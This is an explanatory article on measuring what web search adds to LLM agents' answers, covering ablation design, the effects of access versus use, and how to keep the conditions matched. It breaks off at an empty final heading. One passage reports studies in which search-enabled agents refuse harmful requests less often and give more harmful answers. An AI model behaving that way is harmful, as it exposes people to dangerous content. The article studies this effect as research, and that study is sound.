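# Measuring what a tool such as web search adds to an LLM agent's answers

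## What it means to remove one tool from an agent

A tool ablation is an experiment that measures how much one tool contributes to an AI agent's answers. The experimenter asks the agent the same questions with and without the tool and compares the answers. The tool is usually web search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that search dominates the tool calls in conversation logs donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and that the share of responses involving search has been rising. Although the comparison is easy to run, its results are easy to misread because switching a tool on tends to change several other things too.

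### Model, harness and agent

A large language model takes in a text prompt, produces a text response and stops. On its own, it has no loop and no memory between calls, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Anything the model can state without looking it up comes from training. Researchers call this its parametric knowledge, after the parameters (numerical weights) that training adjusts.

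A model needs software around it, called a harness, to look something up. The harness supplies the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question), runs the tool calls that the model writes, enforces limits, retries what fails and extracts the final answer. An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop, so that it can call tools, read what they return and then answer. Hugging Face prefers "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and keeps "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but notes that in products such as Claude Code, "harness" means everything except the model. The broad sense suits measurement better because any score measures the model and the harness working together, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also points out in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

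The model learns about a tool from a tool definition, which is text in its context (everything the model can read at that moment). In an example from Anthropic's *Define tools*, the definition of a weather tool has a name (`get_weather`), a description of what the tool does, and a schema that requires each call to include a location and allows it to include a temperature unit. To use the tool, the model writes a request in the agreed format, and the harness runs the tool and returns the result.

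Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for Claude's search, shows the loop at work on the birth date of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory:

1. The harness sends the model the question, together with the definition of the search tool.
2. The model writes that it will search, then writes a call to the tool with the query "claude shannon birth date".
3. Anthropic's servers run the search and add the result to the context: the address, title and content of Shannon's Wikipedia article.
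4. The model continues from this longer text. It could search again with a different query, but in this case it has enough.
5. The model answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites the article. The loop ends.

The exchange used 6,039 input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for a one-line answer. It is also a slightly odd example because, according to the same documentation, Claude normally answers questions about established facts without searching, and a birth date from 1916 is surely such a fact. The search may have added only the citation. Asking the same question with search off would test this.

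Step 2 is usually optional, too. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models with search available, GPT-5.3-chat used it for 140 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Having a search tool and using it are therefore different things to measure.

### What is inside a search tool

"Web search" covers a chain of parts, starting with the model writing the query. In the donated conversations, nearly 80% of user prompts were longer than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15, so the model does a good deal of selection before any search engine is involved. When the agent searches more than once, its later queries increasingly borrow terms from the earlier results.

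The next component is the search engine, which finds and ranks pages. Engines differ in how many results they return and which sites they draw on. Amani and colleagues counted an average of about 14 results per query on ChatGPT, 9 on Claude and Grok, and 5 on DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's.

Then the tool has to fetch the pages and shorten their text to fit in the context. In *InfoAgent* (2025), the search function downloads each page the search engine returns, splits it into chunks, and filters and reranks the chunks by relevance to the query. A language model then writes a snippet of at most 128 tokens per page. To get more text, the agent calls a separate browse function, which returns up to 2,048 tokens from one page. This search tool therefore contains a second language model, and some of the apparent benefit of searching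 could come from that model's summaries.

Commercial tools also bundle several functions. OpenAI's web search has separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within a page, plus settings for capping the amount of returned text and choosing between live and cached pages. In recent versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude by default writes and runs code that filters the results before they reach the context. The API turns on code execution automatically to allow this, so enabling one of these versions also enables a second tool.

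These parts matter for accuracy. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) removed only the 25-token snippet shown with each candidate section of a document, and left the ranking, instructions, number of results and fetching unchanged. Accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points across three document collections. The agent made more model calls without the snippets, but the extra searching did not restore the lost accuracy. A finding that "search adds 20 points" is therefore about one tool with particular settings. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) compared three search providers (Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl) by running an agent on each. It converted their output into a common format of up to ten results so that differences in layout would not be mistaken for differences in search.

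### Ablation

Ablation means removing one component of a system, keeping the rest and measuring what changes. The word comes from biology, where an experimenter removes part of an organism to learn what that part did. Allen Newell brought the term into AI in 1975, in a tutorial on programs for understanding speech. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits him with the name and the analogy. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), his motive was that people can build every part of a system deliberately and still not know how much each part contributes. That seems at least as true of an agent, whose central component is trained rather than designed by hand.

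The method requires that the system still work without the removed part. Removing the model from an agent is uninformative because the agent then produces no answers. Removing search meets the requirement because the model still answers from parametric knowledge.

Answering with all tools removed is called closed-book, by analogy with exams. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) compares using an outside source to taking an open-book exam, and tests how well models answer without one. Later benchmarks are designed to measure this ability. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses single-fact questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia. Models have very probably seen Wikipedia in training, so a run without web search tests recall. An agent that loses search but keeps a calculator is not strictly closed-book, a distinction that matters when an agent has several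 tools.

### The basic comparison

Suppose an experimenter asks an agent ten questions with search off, then asks the same questions with search on, keeping the model and prompts unchanged. Each set-up is called a condition. The results here are invented.

| Question | Search off | Search on | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Capital of a large country | right | right | 0 |
| 2. Birth date of a famous scientist | right | right | 0 |
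| 3. Author of a classic novel | right | right | 0 |
| 4. Boiling point of a common metal | right | right | 0 |
| 5. Founding year of a small museum | right | wrong | −1 |
| 6. Yesterday's closing price of a share | wrong | right | +1 |
| 7. Winner of last month's local election | wrong | right | +1 |
| 8. Current head of a mid-sized company | wrong | right | +1 |
| 9. Attendance at a village fair in 1987 | wrong | wrong | 0 |
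| 10. Middle name of a minor official | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| Total right | 5 | 7 | +2 |

The agent goes from five right answers out of ten to seven, a gain of 20 percentage points. Three answers improve, one gets worse and six stay the same. The museum question might go wrong because the search turns up a museum with the same name in another town.

Search sometimes makes real answers worse. Amani and colleagues took the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, collected answers with search disabled as well, and had a language model score both sets on a scale up to 5. GPT-5.3-chat's average factuality score was 3.50 with search and 2.81 without. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41), although its answers with search were more complete. The GPT gain is a much more reliable finding than the Claude drop, because the Claude difference is small and the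 scoring model came within one point of human annotators only 67–77% of the time.

Any such comparison credits the tool with the whole difference between the columns, which is fair only if nothing else differed. A confound is anything besides the tool that differs between the conditions and could explain the difference in answers. The tool definition is a good example. When a request to Claude includes tools, Anthropic's API builds a special system prompt that contains the definitions and instructs the model to use them. A request without tools has no such text. Now suppose that this text, by itself, makes the model more reluctant to answer from memory. On question 5 the model might then decline to give a founding year that it would otherwise have got right. The table would charge the loss to search, although no web page had anything to do with it. (One remedy is a control condition with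 a no-op tool, which the model can call but which returns nothing useful.)

### Why people run such comparisons

One reason is money, since Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches. It says that a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparative question can take ten or more. If the agent in the table had searched once per question, the ten searches would have cost 10 cents and added two right answers, at 5 cents each. Tokens cost extra, and search results count as input tokens both while the agent keeps searching and in later turns of the conversation. Five cents is a good price for a right answer about an election, but too much to pay for the capital of a large country, which the model could already name.

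Another reason to remove tools is to understand what a benchmark score means. A high score on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web, may partly reflect something other than skill at searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models without any tools. Across 24 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the models still answered between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, with an average of 38.9%. Retrieval cannot have produced those answers, although four attempts is a generous allowance and a correct answer without tools does not prove that the model had memorized it. The comparison also reveals differences between models that a single score would hide. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools and gained 28.5 points from search, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro started from 20.4 and gained 49.4.

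A tool often changes a model's safety behavior, such as its readiness to refuse harmful requests, and the same comparison can show this change. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The safest model gave harmful answers 1.9% of the time on its own and 11.2% of the time as a search agent. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that refusals fell on all four of its benchmarks once agents could retrieve outside information. On tests of social bias, some of these agents refused even less often than models that their makers describe as uncensored.

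Researchers agree less about the cause. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* suggests that it may be the instructions that come with retrieval ("search the web", "summarize content"), which steer the model toward completing a task. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, attributes part of the effect to the tools' output, which makes the original harmful request less prominent in the context as it accumulates. Repeating the request and its image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals, which supports this explanation. But *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change was already present when the model could see the tool but had not yet been told to act. Both explanations could be true, and simply comparing answers with the tool on and off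 cannot separate them, because the tool's definition and its output arrive together.

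## Choose the effect to measure: access, use or retrieved content

When search is switched on, a model can search, and it does so on some questions. Each search adds text to the context. An experimenter can measure the effect of having access to search, of using it, or of the text it retrieves. These effects can differ in size and even in sign.

The right effect to measure depends on the decision being made. A company deciding whether to turn search on for all its users needs to know how much the average answer improves. If it pays for each search, it also needs to know whether the searches help. Before it pays more for a better search engine, it should check that the retrieved text is what improves the answers.

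### Definitions and notation

For a given question, let Y(1) be the score of the agent's answer when the agent has the tool, and Y(0) the score when it does not. When the agent has the tool, let D = 1 if it calls the tool and D = 0 if it does not.

- Effect of access = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]
- Effect of use = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1]

E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "counting only questions where". The effect of access is therefore an average over every question, while the effect of use is an average over only the questions where the model calls the tool. *Causal Inference* (2025), an overview of the statistical theory, calls the quantity in the lower formula the effect of treatment on the treated, and suggests it for judging whether a program works for the people who take part in it.

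The effect of retrieved content requires one more score. Let Y(empty) be the score when a no-op tool replaces the real one.

- Effect of retrieved content = E[Y(1) − Y(empty) | D = 1]

The model decides whether to make its first call before it sees any results, so D = 1 selects the same questions in both conditions, apart from chance variation between runs. The rest of the effect of use, E[Y(empty) − Y(0) | D = 1], comes from other things, such as the tool definition or the extra step of writing a query.

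The invented ten-question table above shows how access and use are related. Suppose the agent searched on questions 5 to 10 and answered the first four from memory. Search added a net two right answers, which is 20 points over all ten questions (access) but 33 points over the six it searched on (use). In general:

Effect of access = (share searched × effect of use) + (share not searched × effect of unused access)

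Access to search could change an agent's answers even when it doesn't search, since the tool definition is in the context either way. A control condition can test for this. If unused access changes nothing, the effect of access is the effect of use multiplied by the share of questions on which the agent searches. With an effect of use of 33 points and searches on 60% of questions, the effect of access is about 20 points.

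### Patients who never take the drug

Medical researchers have long had the same problem, because some patients in a trial never take the drug they were assigned. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, define the effect of assignment as the difference between assigning everyone to one treatment and everyone to the other, regardless of what patients then take. This effect shrinks as more patients skip the drug, but it still measures exactly what assignment does, so Hernán and colleagues reject the common description of it as "biased towards the null". Likewise, if a model seldom searches, a small effect of access accurately reflects what that agent's users get from it.

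The two effects can differ substantially. *Non-adherence in randomised controlled trials* (Mostazir, Buckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes seven depression trials. In one of them, a trial of cognitive behavioral therapy called IPCRESS, 61% of the patients offered therapy took enough of it to count as compliers. The offer lowered depression scores by 7.04 points on average, and therapy lowered them by an estimated 11.41 points among compliers. Rearranging the equation above gives a similar figure (7.04 divided by 0.61 is about 11.5). Both the estimate and the equation assume that an offer does nothing for patients who don't take it up.

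The effect among compliers has to be estimated because nobody can tell which patients in the control group would have complied. A simpler analysis compares the compliers with the whole control group, but for IPCRESS it gave 7.47 points, well below the estimate of 11.41. The problem is easier with language models, because an experimenter can run a model with search on, note which prompts it searched for, and then rerun those prompts with search off.

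Without that rerun, comparing the cases that took the treatment with those that did not can give a misleading estimate of its effect. In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had survived a heart attack, men who took their placebo regularly had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than men who did not. An inert pill is unlikely to have caused this gap, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. Adjusting for the men's health and habits before and during the trial cut the gap to 2.5 points. A better method, which Murray and Hernán (2018) describe in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, gave estimates between −0.7 and 4.5 points, all compatible with zero.

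### The same mistake with search

Amani and colleagues collected the scores needed to see this mistake in search agents. They scored the prompts on which each model searched, both with search on and with it off, and the prompts it chose to answer without searching. The table gives the average factuality scores and how many of the 1,000 prompts each model searched on. The last three columns are calculated from the others. The calculation for the effect of access assumes that having search available changes nothing when a model doesn't use it.

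| Model | Prompts searched | With search | Same prompts, search disabled | Prompts not searched | Effect of use | Searched minus unsearched | Effect of access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 | +0.69 | −0.47 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 | −0.12 | −1.07 | −0.10 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 | +0.51 | −0.61 | +0.39 |
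| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 | +0.63 | −0.72 | +0.37 |

Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score by 0.69 on the prompts where the model used it. Someone who had only the search-on run would compare 3.50 on searched prompts with 3.97 on unsearched ones and wrongly conclude that search lowered factuality by 0.47. The comparison misleads because the model searched on prompts that were harder for it. With search disabled, it scored 2.81 on those prompts, 1.16 below its score on the unsearched ones, and search narrowed that gap to 0.47.

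The comparison also gets the sign wrong for Grok and DeepSeek. For Claude, it exaggerates a loss of 0.12 about ninefold.

The models rank differently by the effect of use than by the effect of access. GPT-5.3-chat gained the most per searched prompt, but it searched on only 14% of prompts, so its gain over all 1,000 prompts was about 0.10. Grok gained less per searched prompt but nearly four times as much overall. Both rankings are correct, and a reader who sees only one could misjudge which model benefits more from search.

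Claude searched most often and was the only model whose factuality fell. Its relevance also fell slightly, from 3.85 to 3.72. The factuality loss has a p-value of 0.0038, so chance variation between prompts is unlikely to explain it. The language model that did the scoring may still have made a systematic error, especially as the human annotators who checked it agreed with each other on factuality barely more than they would have by chance. Frequent searching alone can't explain the loss, because Grok searched nearly as often and gained 0.51.

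*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked four models for numerical estimates on topics such as health and personality, and let them decide when to search. Here too, optional search made the answers significantly worse overall (p = 0.009). The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and 77% for Gemini Pro. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but that improvement was not statistically significant. These are effects of access to search, and the test was small, with 25 questions per dataset.

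The effect of access also depends on the mix of questions. Half of the 1,000 ChatGPT prompts that Amani and colleagues used had originally triggered a search, but only about 6% of turns in the full set of donated conversations involved one. GPT-5.3-chat's gain of 0.10 would therefore probably be smaller on ordinary traffic.

Amani and colleagues didn't report search-disabled scores for the prompts on which the agent didn't search, so the assumption about unused access is untested. They also didn't run a condition with a no-op tool, so the 0.69 can't be attributed to the retrieved text alone.

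### What makes a model search

The effect of use covers only the questions where the model decides to search, and that decision depends partly on the harness. To test how much the search instructions affect it, Amani and colleagues took those instructions from the system prompts of three OpenAI models, which outsiders had extracted and published, and gave each model the instructions written for the others. The o4-mini instructions include the phrase "err on the side of over-browsing". The GPT-5.3-chat instructions list requests that need no search, such as greetings and translations of text the user has supplied.

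o4-mini searched on 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's, a drop of about a quarter. GPT-5.3-chat changed much less in absolute terms, from 140 searches with its own instructions to 169 with o4-mini's. The choice of model matters more, since o4-mini searched over three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat under either set of instructions. But the instructions matter enough that any report of an effect of use should state them.

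Changing the instructions could alter the effect of use even if the model and the search engine stay the same. If an instruction to search less mostly removes useless searches, the average benefit of the remaining searches will go up. The swap experiment counted searches but did not score the answers, so whether this happened is unknown.

The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked five commercial models about news published after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of questions that contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", but on 82% of those without one. For Grok 4 Fast the figures were 99% and 77%. (Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions overall, but answered 38 of those 39 correctly.) Rewording a question can therefore move it into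 or out of the group to which the effect of use applies, even if it still asks for the same fact.

Chance also partly determines which prompts a model searches on. The 140 prompts behind GPT-5.3-chat's gain are those it searched on in a single run, and another run might give a somewhat different set. Pathirage and Srijomkwan ran each question only once per condition, so their results can't show how stable the decision to search is. An experimenter can measure this by running the search-on condition several times and recording how often the model searches on each question. A question that triggers a search in half the runs then counts half as much toward the effect of use as one that always does.

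### Optional and forced search

Forcing the model to search on every question removes its decision about whether to search from the measurement. The medical parallel is the per-protocol effect, the difference there would be if all patients had followed their assigned treatment. Hernán and colleagues warn that people commonly mistake it for the effect among patients who did follow it. Similarly, the effect of forced search is an average over all questions, whereas the effect of use covers only those on which the model chose to search.

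Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran seven models with no tool, with an optional tool and with a tool they had to use. In one task, the models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 entities (people, places, products and so on) mentioned in real chats. In another, they answered 500 questions from ChatGPT users. The scores below are the share of claims in an answer that a language model with web access judged correct.

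| Model and task | No search | Optional search (share searched) | Forced search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B, user questions | 0.53 | 0.57 (38%) | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, entities | 0.61 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, entities | 0.70 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5, entities | 0.85 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.86 |

Mistral never searched on the entity task when search was optional, so the effect of access was zero. Forcing it to search raised its score by 0.13. Testing only optional search would not have shown that the tool could help this model.

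GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the opposite problem on user questions, where optional search improved its answers and forced search made them worse. Searching on 38% of the questions raised the overall average by 0.04, or about 0.1 per searched question. Forcing it to search on the other 62% as well then lowered the average by 0.12, or about 0.2 for each of those questions. The model therefore seems to have chosen fairly well when to search. This assumes that forced searches are as good as voluntary ones, which may be false if the model writes worse queries when it would not otherwise have searched.

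### Need, utility and affordability

Wu and colleagues use these conditions to judge individual calls. They separate three properties:

- *Need*: the model's score without the tool is below an acceptable level. For the entity task, that level was 0.9 out of 1.
- *Utility*: the score with forced search minus the score without the tool, on the same question. It can be negative.
- *Affordability*: whether the gain is worth the cost of the call.

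The average utility over all questions is the effect of forced search. Need sets an upper limit on utility, because an answer that already scores 0.8 can gain at most 0.2. Need depends only on the model and the question, but utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it, which made utility much harder to predict. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations predicted need better than most of the models' own statements did, but they were unreliable for utility.

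On the entity task, GPT-OSS-120B scored below 0.9 without search on 350 of the 500 entities, and forced search moved its score into a higher band (low, middle or high) on 44% of them. On the other 150, where it had scored at least 0.9 alone, search moved its score into a lower band 32% of the time. Some of those losses are probably noise, because when answers are selected for their high scores, a second attempt tends to score lower even without a tool. Running the no-tool condition twice would show how much of the 32% to subtract.

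At least one loss clearly came from the retrieved text. When asked what it knew about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the color, and all its claims were judged correct. The search results were about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and a women's football team in New Jersey. With these results in its context, the model wrote about the clubs instead, and its score fell to 0.58. The question was ambiguous, so switching to football was not itself a mistake, but the new answer contained factual errors about the clubs.

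To estimate how much better the decisions about when to search could be, Wu and colleagues calculated the score from searching only where search turned out to help. For GPT-OSS-120B on entities, this was 0.81, compared with 0.72 when the model decided for itself and 0.76 when it always searched. An agent could reach 0.81 only by luck, since it would otherwise have to know its scores with and without search in advance. Picking the better of two noisy scores also inflates the figure. The 512-token limit on the models' output may have lowered all the scores, particularly for models that reason at length.

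Affordability matters when the budget covers only a limited number of searches, which are best used on the questions with the largest positive utility. Wu and colleagues gave the models a budget of $10,000 for a set of questions and varied the price of a search. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent, even when the prompt stated how many searches they had left. When the prompt gave only the price, the budget and the number of searches so far, no model kept its searching under control.

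## Build two conditions that differ only in the tool

The scores Y(1) and Y(0) should come from runs that differ only in whether the agent has the tool. A perfect match is impossible because adding a tool also adds its definition to the prompt. Experimenters therefore need to decide which text may change, keep everything else fixed, and check the requests before paying for the full run.

### Why the prompt has to change

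OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the API inserts tool definitions into the system message, in a syntax the models learned in training. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Anthropic's API adds its own text to a request with tools, on top of the definitions. This text takes up 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and 675 for Claude Opus 4.7, so changing the model version changes the text too.

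A little extra text can change an answer even when the tool is useless for the question. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) repeated 2,945 trials that models had answered correctly in a baseline condition, this time with an unnecessary tool available. The models got 1,056 (36%) of them wrong, often without calling the tool. Google's Flash-Lite, for example, had correctly identified an anemometer, which measures wind speed. With the tool present, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Luck doesn't explain that reply, but some of the 1,056 would probably have gone wrong on any second attempt, because a set of correct answers includes some lucky ones.

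Deleting a tool from the list also changes a model's internal activations. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) kept each request fixed and deleted the tool it called for. Llama 3.1 8B then named a different tool for 13 of 15 requests. Its final-layer activations after the deletion correctly predicted 9 of those 13 substitutes, while its activations before the deletion predicted 1.

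The wording and position of a tool's definition also affect how often a model calls it. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called its tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of episodes, depending on which of three descriptions it was given. Moving the description into the system prompt changed each model's highest call rate by 24 to 51 percentage points. Experimenters who write their own search tool should therefore settle on one definition before the test and publish it word for word.

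The opposite mistake is to mention a tool that isn't there. If the system prompt says to search when unsure, a model without search may write a search call that never runs, or describe a search that never happened. Either could count as a wrong answer, and search would then appear to fix an error that the prompt caused. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests for this kind of invention with user requests that need a tool and a system prompt that provides none.

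Deleting every mention of tools does not fully solve the problem. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) gave OpenAI's open model 651 pieces of reasoning text with no tool definitions, and the model still tried to call tools from its training. It most often tried to call a command-line tool, in 4.8% of cases. The rate could be different on ordinary factual questions, but a harness should at least record such attempts.

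### Three ways to write the prompt

Suppose the system prompt for the search-on condition ends with "You can search the web. Search when you are unsure." The experimenter has to decide what to do with those two sentences in the search-off condition.

One policy is to send identical prompt text in both conditions. Any sentences about search then have to be removed from both, or the search-off prompt will mention a tool the model lacks. In the search condition, the only information about the tool comes from its definition. This isolates the tool well but makes the agent less realistic. Search instructions change how often a model searches, so the result may not hold for a product that includes them.

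Another policy is to describe only the tools the agent has, so the two sentences appear only when search is on. The difference between conditions then measures the combined effect of search and its instructions, which is usually what a company would be switching on, but it doesn't separate out how much of the gain came from the instructions. Accidental changes are also more likely under this policy, because someone adapting a prompt for an agent with search might add "be thorough" or "check your answer", which could improve answers from memory too.

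The third policy keeps the tool in the prompt but prevents the model from calling it. In Anthropic's API, setting `tool_choice` to `none` does this, and the 286 extra tokens stay in the prompt. OpenAI has a setting of the same name, which it describes as imitating a request with no functions, and a separate `allowed_tools` setting that restricts calls without changing the list of definitions. Under this policy, the two conditions have nearly identical prompts. But the search-off answers come from a model whose prompt lists a tool it cannot use, so they may differ from what users without search would get. If listing the tool makes the model withhold correct answers it would otherwise give, the search-off score will be too low and the comparison will overstate the benefit of search.

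In an invented example, an agent answers 50% of questions correctly with no tool, 46% with a visible but disabled tool, and 70% with working search. Search adds 20 points compared with no tool and 24 compared with the disabled tool. The effect of access is 20 points, because a user without search has no disabled tool in the prompt. The other 4 points come from the disabled tool lowering the agent's score, and they should not be counted as a benefit of search.

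For most product decisions, the best default is to describe only the tools available in each condition and keep the prompts otherwise identical. Using the same prompt text in both conditions is better for research on the tool itself. The disabled tool is most useful as an extra condition, in the same role as a no-op tool.

### How providers switch search on and off

In the agent service that OpenAI's *Web search* describes, including `web_search` in the agent's list of tools turns search on. Leaving it out turns search off, even if the prompt asks for a search. Setting the tool's mode to `disabled` has the same effect as leaving it out, so the agent does not see the tool at all.

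Test questions should also not mention searching, because an agent with search turned off can't do it. OpenAI's own example is a request to search NASA's website for why Mars looks red. Without search, one model might explain that iron minerals rust, while another might reply that it can't access the website. The second reply would count as a failure of knowledge, although the model may know the answer.

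Search defaults differ between services. Anthropic's Managed Agents service includes search in its default agent toolset, so an experimenter who adds the toolset without mentioning search still gets it. OpenAI's `gpt-5-search-api` model searches before every answer, whereas models using OpenAI's newer `web_search` tool can answer without searching. Comparing `gpt-5-search-api` with ordinary GPT-5 would change the model as well as force a search.

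Turning search on can also change settings that seem unrelated:

- GPT-5 cannot search at its `minimal` reasoning effort. If the search-off runs use that level, the search-on runs get extra reasoning along with the tool.
- OpenAI limits the context window to 128,000 tokens for web search, even for models that can otherwise read more.
- Forcing Claude to call a tool skips the thinking it might otherwise do before the call, according to Anthropic. A comparison of optional with forced search then also compares thinking with not thinking. Anthropic's newest models reject forced calls altogether.
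- The recent versions of Claude's search tool that filter results with code stop doing so if the request sets `allowed_callers` to `direct`. This keeps a second tool out of the comparison.

### What to hold fixed and what to log

| Setting | How it can differ between conditions | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | A name ending in "latest" can point to a new model halfway through the test | Use a dated version and log it with every run |
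| Reasoning effort | Search may require a higher level | Set one level explicitly for both conditions |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | The harness may use other defaults when tools are present | Send the same values and repeat each question |
| Output cap | Queries and remarks use up tokens before the answer | Set the cap well above what either condition needs and log cut-off responses |
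| Answer format | One condition may use a different format or an extra step to extract the answer | Use the same format and extraction in both |
| Number of calls | The agent may hit a search limit, or search far more on some questions | Set one limit and log every call, query and error |
| Retries | A run with search can fail in more ways | Apply one rule to both and log each attempt |
| Order of runs | Services and web pages change from day to day | Alternate the conditions question by question and log the time |

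Giving both conditions the same output cap can be unfair to the one with search. Anthropic's example search for Claude Shannon's birth date used 931 output tokens to produce a one-sentence answer. A cap of 300 would leave enough room to answer from memory but would cut off a response like that one, possibly before the date.

The answer format can determine whether a model uses the tool. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* tested several wordings of the same task, each with its own clause about the output format. On one set of tasks, Qwen2.5 72B's tool-call rate varied by 99 percentage points across the wordings. When every wording ended with the same sentence instead, the variation disappeared. Results for smaller models were less consistent, and for Qwen3 8B the variation on those tasks grew from 10 to 21 points.

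When Claude's search tool fails, the API still returns a success status and puts the error inside the response, according to Anthropic. A harness that checks only the status will record an ordinary search-on run, even though the agent received no results. Failed searches also count toward the search limit. A search that works but matches nothing returns an empty list, which is worth logging separately from an error because an outage and an unhelpful search engine have different remedies.

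### Five models and several accidental differences

Pathirage and Srijomkwan audited their own code and published the faults, giving an unusually full account of how such differences arise. Half of their 400 multiple-choice questions tested general knowledge, and half tested facts from news articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025. Every question offered "not enough information" as a fifth option. Five models each answered every question with and without its maker's search tool, for a total of 4,000 runs.

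One difference in the prompts was deliberate. With search on, the system prompt gained a sentence telling the model to search only for current information or for obscure facts it didn't know. The audit found several others:

- GPT-5 mini never received the shared system prompt or the extra sentence, in either condition.
- Grok 4 Fast received a stray instruction about extracting invoice data, but only with search on.
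- Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered in one call without search and in two calls with it. The second call turned the free-text answer into a choice of option. For Gemini and Mistral, it saw neither the question nor the options.
- The code recorded a search by Gemini whenever the response contained any candidate answer, so it recorded one on all 400 questions.

Retries added another difference between the conditions. About 42% of first-attempt outputs were unreadable, so the code retried with a stricter format instruction, which meant that some answers came from a different prompt. Only 17 runs failed after the retries, but 16 of them had search on.

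All five models answered at least 98.5% of the general-knowledge questions correctly without search, so only the news questions left much room for improvement. The figures below show accuracy on the news questions, with "not enough information" counted as wrong.

| Model | Search off | Search on | What else changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% | Nothing that the audit found |
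| Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% | Extra sentence, invoice instruction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 59% | Extra sentence, second call |
| Mistral Small | 39% | 42% | Extra sentence, second call |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 26% | Extra sentence, second call |

GPT-5 mini's gain of 46 points is the most trustworthy of the five results. Its system prompt was missing by mistake, so its two conditions differed only in the tool. The mistake does spoil comparisons between GPT-5 mini and the other four models, which were all told to search sparingly.

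Grok's gain of 59 points can also still be credited to search. An irrelevant sentence about invoices could hardly produce it, and the sentence discouraging search would more likely have reduced it. Gemini's gain of 27 points is less certain and may understate how much search helped, because the second call may have lost some right answers. The effect of use for Gemini is unknown, since nobody can tell which questions it searched on. Pathirage and Srijomkwan rightly exclude its search behavior from their comparisons. Google returns Gemini's search queries in a field called `groundingMetadata`, which would have been a valid indicator of when it searched.

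Mistral Small's 38 right answers from 39 searches and its low search rate also remain valid, because both come from the search-on runs alone and differences between the conditions cannot distort them. The low search rate may partly reflect the instruction to search sparingly, however. On 90 of the 152 news questions where it didn't search, Mistral chose "not enough information", although a search could have supplied that information.

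The 38 right answers don't measure what search added. Mistral's overall accuracy rose by only 3 points, from about 78 right answers to 80 (with nine failed runs excluded from the second figure). It got 42 of the 152 unsearched questions right. If adding search lost it no right answers on those questions, it must have already been able to answer at least 27 of the 39 questions it searched on. That is 69%, for a model that got 39% right overall without search. This is possible if Mistral happened to search on easy questions. More likely, the extra sentence or the second call lost it some right answers on questions where it never searched. Comparing the two conditions question by question would show which explanation is correct.

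We can conclude little about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its indicator showed searches on 124 news questions, but the model chose "not enough information" on 79 of them. In 31 of those 79, its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, as if it had never seen the search results. The cap of 100 output tokens, the second call or a false indicator could each explain this, so the 7-point gain reflects this harness more than Claude with search.

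### When the framework changes along with the tool

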